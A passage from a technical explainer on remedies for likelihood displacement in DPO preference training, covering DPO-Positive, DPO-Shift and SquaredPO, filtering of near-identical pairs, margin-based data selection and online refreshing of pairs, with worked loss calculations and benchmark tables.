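$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda\max(0,\,-\Delta_w)\big]\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the kettle example, the chosen response has lost 5 nats and the rejected one 15. With a $\lambda$ of 5, the penalty is 25 nats, so the bracket equals −15 and the loss is 1.70. Ordinary DPO gives the pair a loss of 0.313. DPO-Positive therefore treats it as worse than an untrained pair, despite its correct ranking. If the chosen response had kept its probability and the rejected one had lost 10 nats, both losses would be 0.313.

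The protection reduces accuracy. Im and colleagues found that DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term lost more held-out reward accuracy than the other methods they compared. Their remedy penalises any change in the combined per-token probability of the two responses. In the three-answer kettle example, that total falls from 0.80 to 0.75 under policy A and to 0.05 under policy B. The penalty is a weight times the squared logarithm of the ratio of the new total to the original, so policy B's penalty is about 1,800 times policy A's even though their DPO losses are equal. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative improvements of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

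DPO-Shift takes another route and reduces the credit for pushing the rejected response down. It multiplies $\Delta_l$ by a factor $f$ below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w - f\,\Delta_l]\big)$$

If both responses lose another 100 nats of log-probability, DPO's margin doesn't change, but with an $f$ of 0.95 and a beta of 0.1, DPO-Shift's margin falls by 0.5, so the shared decline raises its loss. To measure how often such a remedy is relevant, Yang and colleagues compared gradients on UltraFeedback's test pairs. For 71.4% of the pairs, a small step that made the rejected response less likely would also have made the chosen one less likely.

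An $f$ above 1 does the opposite and rewards a shared decline. When they tried 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

Lower values of $f$ protected the chosen response more but reduced preference accuracy. Values near 0.95 left accuracy almost unchanged. The next table gives MT-Bench scores judged by GPT-4o.

| Setting | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
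| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |

Setting $f$ to 0.5 clearly gave up some of DPO's benefit. The advantage over DPO at higher values is less certain. Llama's score drops by 0.29 when $f$ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, which is more than its best gain over DPO, so much of the variation may be noise. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO when $f$ was close to 1. However, they told the judge to consider closeness to the dataset's reference answer as well as quality, which favours a method designed to keep the chosen response likely.

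Reducing displacement doesn't necessarily improve the model. SquaredPO, the method proposed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, kept chosen probabilities much steadier than DPO. It was slightly better than DPO at coding, worse at science and mathematics, and about equal otherwise. IPO, which limits the margin, barely moved either reward in the ACPO study. These remedies make most sense when the model's samples have deteriorated. A falling chosen log-probability alone is a weak reason to accept their drawbacks.

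### Changing the pairs

When displacement comes from pairs of very similar responses, removing those pairs deals with the cause. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding a supervised term to the loss kept refusal rates from falling, but filtering out pairs with high CHES scores raised them further. Computing the scores takes only one forward pass over the dataset, but the filter discarded 95% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

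Filtering this severely suits a narrow task in which most pairs contain two near-identical refusals. For general training, some evidence supports keeping difficult pairs. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) scored each pair with a model already trained with DPO and kept the 10% with the smallest margins. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on these pairs, on a random 10% and on the full dataset.

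| Dataset | Smallest margins (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected tenth matched or beat the full dataset each time, although most of the differences are too small to be certain with 805 prompts. A random tenth did almost as well as the full dataset, and better on Skywork, which suggests that these datasets contain many redundant pairs. For three of the four datasets, reward models trained on the full dataset were more accurate on RewardBench than those trained on the same selections, so the data that produced the best judged responses usually didn't produce the best accuracy.

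The method takes four forward passes per pair and needs an existing model trained with DPO. It ranks pairs by signed margin, so pairs on which that model disagrees with the label come first. If a dataset has many wrong labels, the selected tenth could contain a large share of them, so it's worth reading a sample of that tenth before training. A pair can have a small margin without a high CHES score, because two responses can differ greatly in content and still be close in quality.

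The most expensive remedy is to replace old pairs with new ones from the current policy. Each refresh requires at least two samples per prompt and a new round of labels. The best evidence that this is worth the expense comes from Tang, Guo and colleagues' experiments, in which online training outperformed offline training.

After a refresh, accuracy on the original held-out pairs may stay near 50% while the win rate rises, as it did in those experiments. Accuracy on the new pairs isn't comparable between rounds, since each round contains different responses, and often closer ones. The win rate stays comparable if every round uses the same prompts and measures the policy against the starting model's saved responses. When most new pairs end in a tie, the policy will learn little from further rounds with the same prompts, and the labelling budget is better spent on harder prompts.
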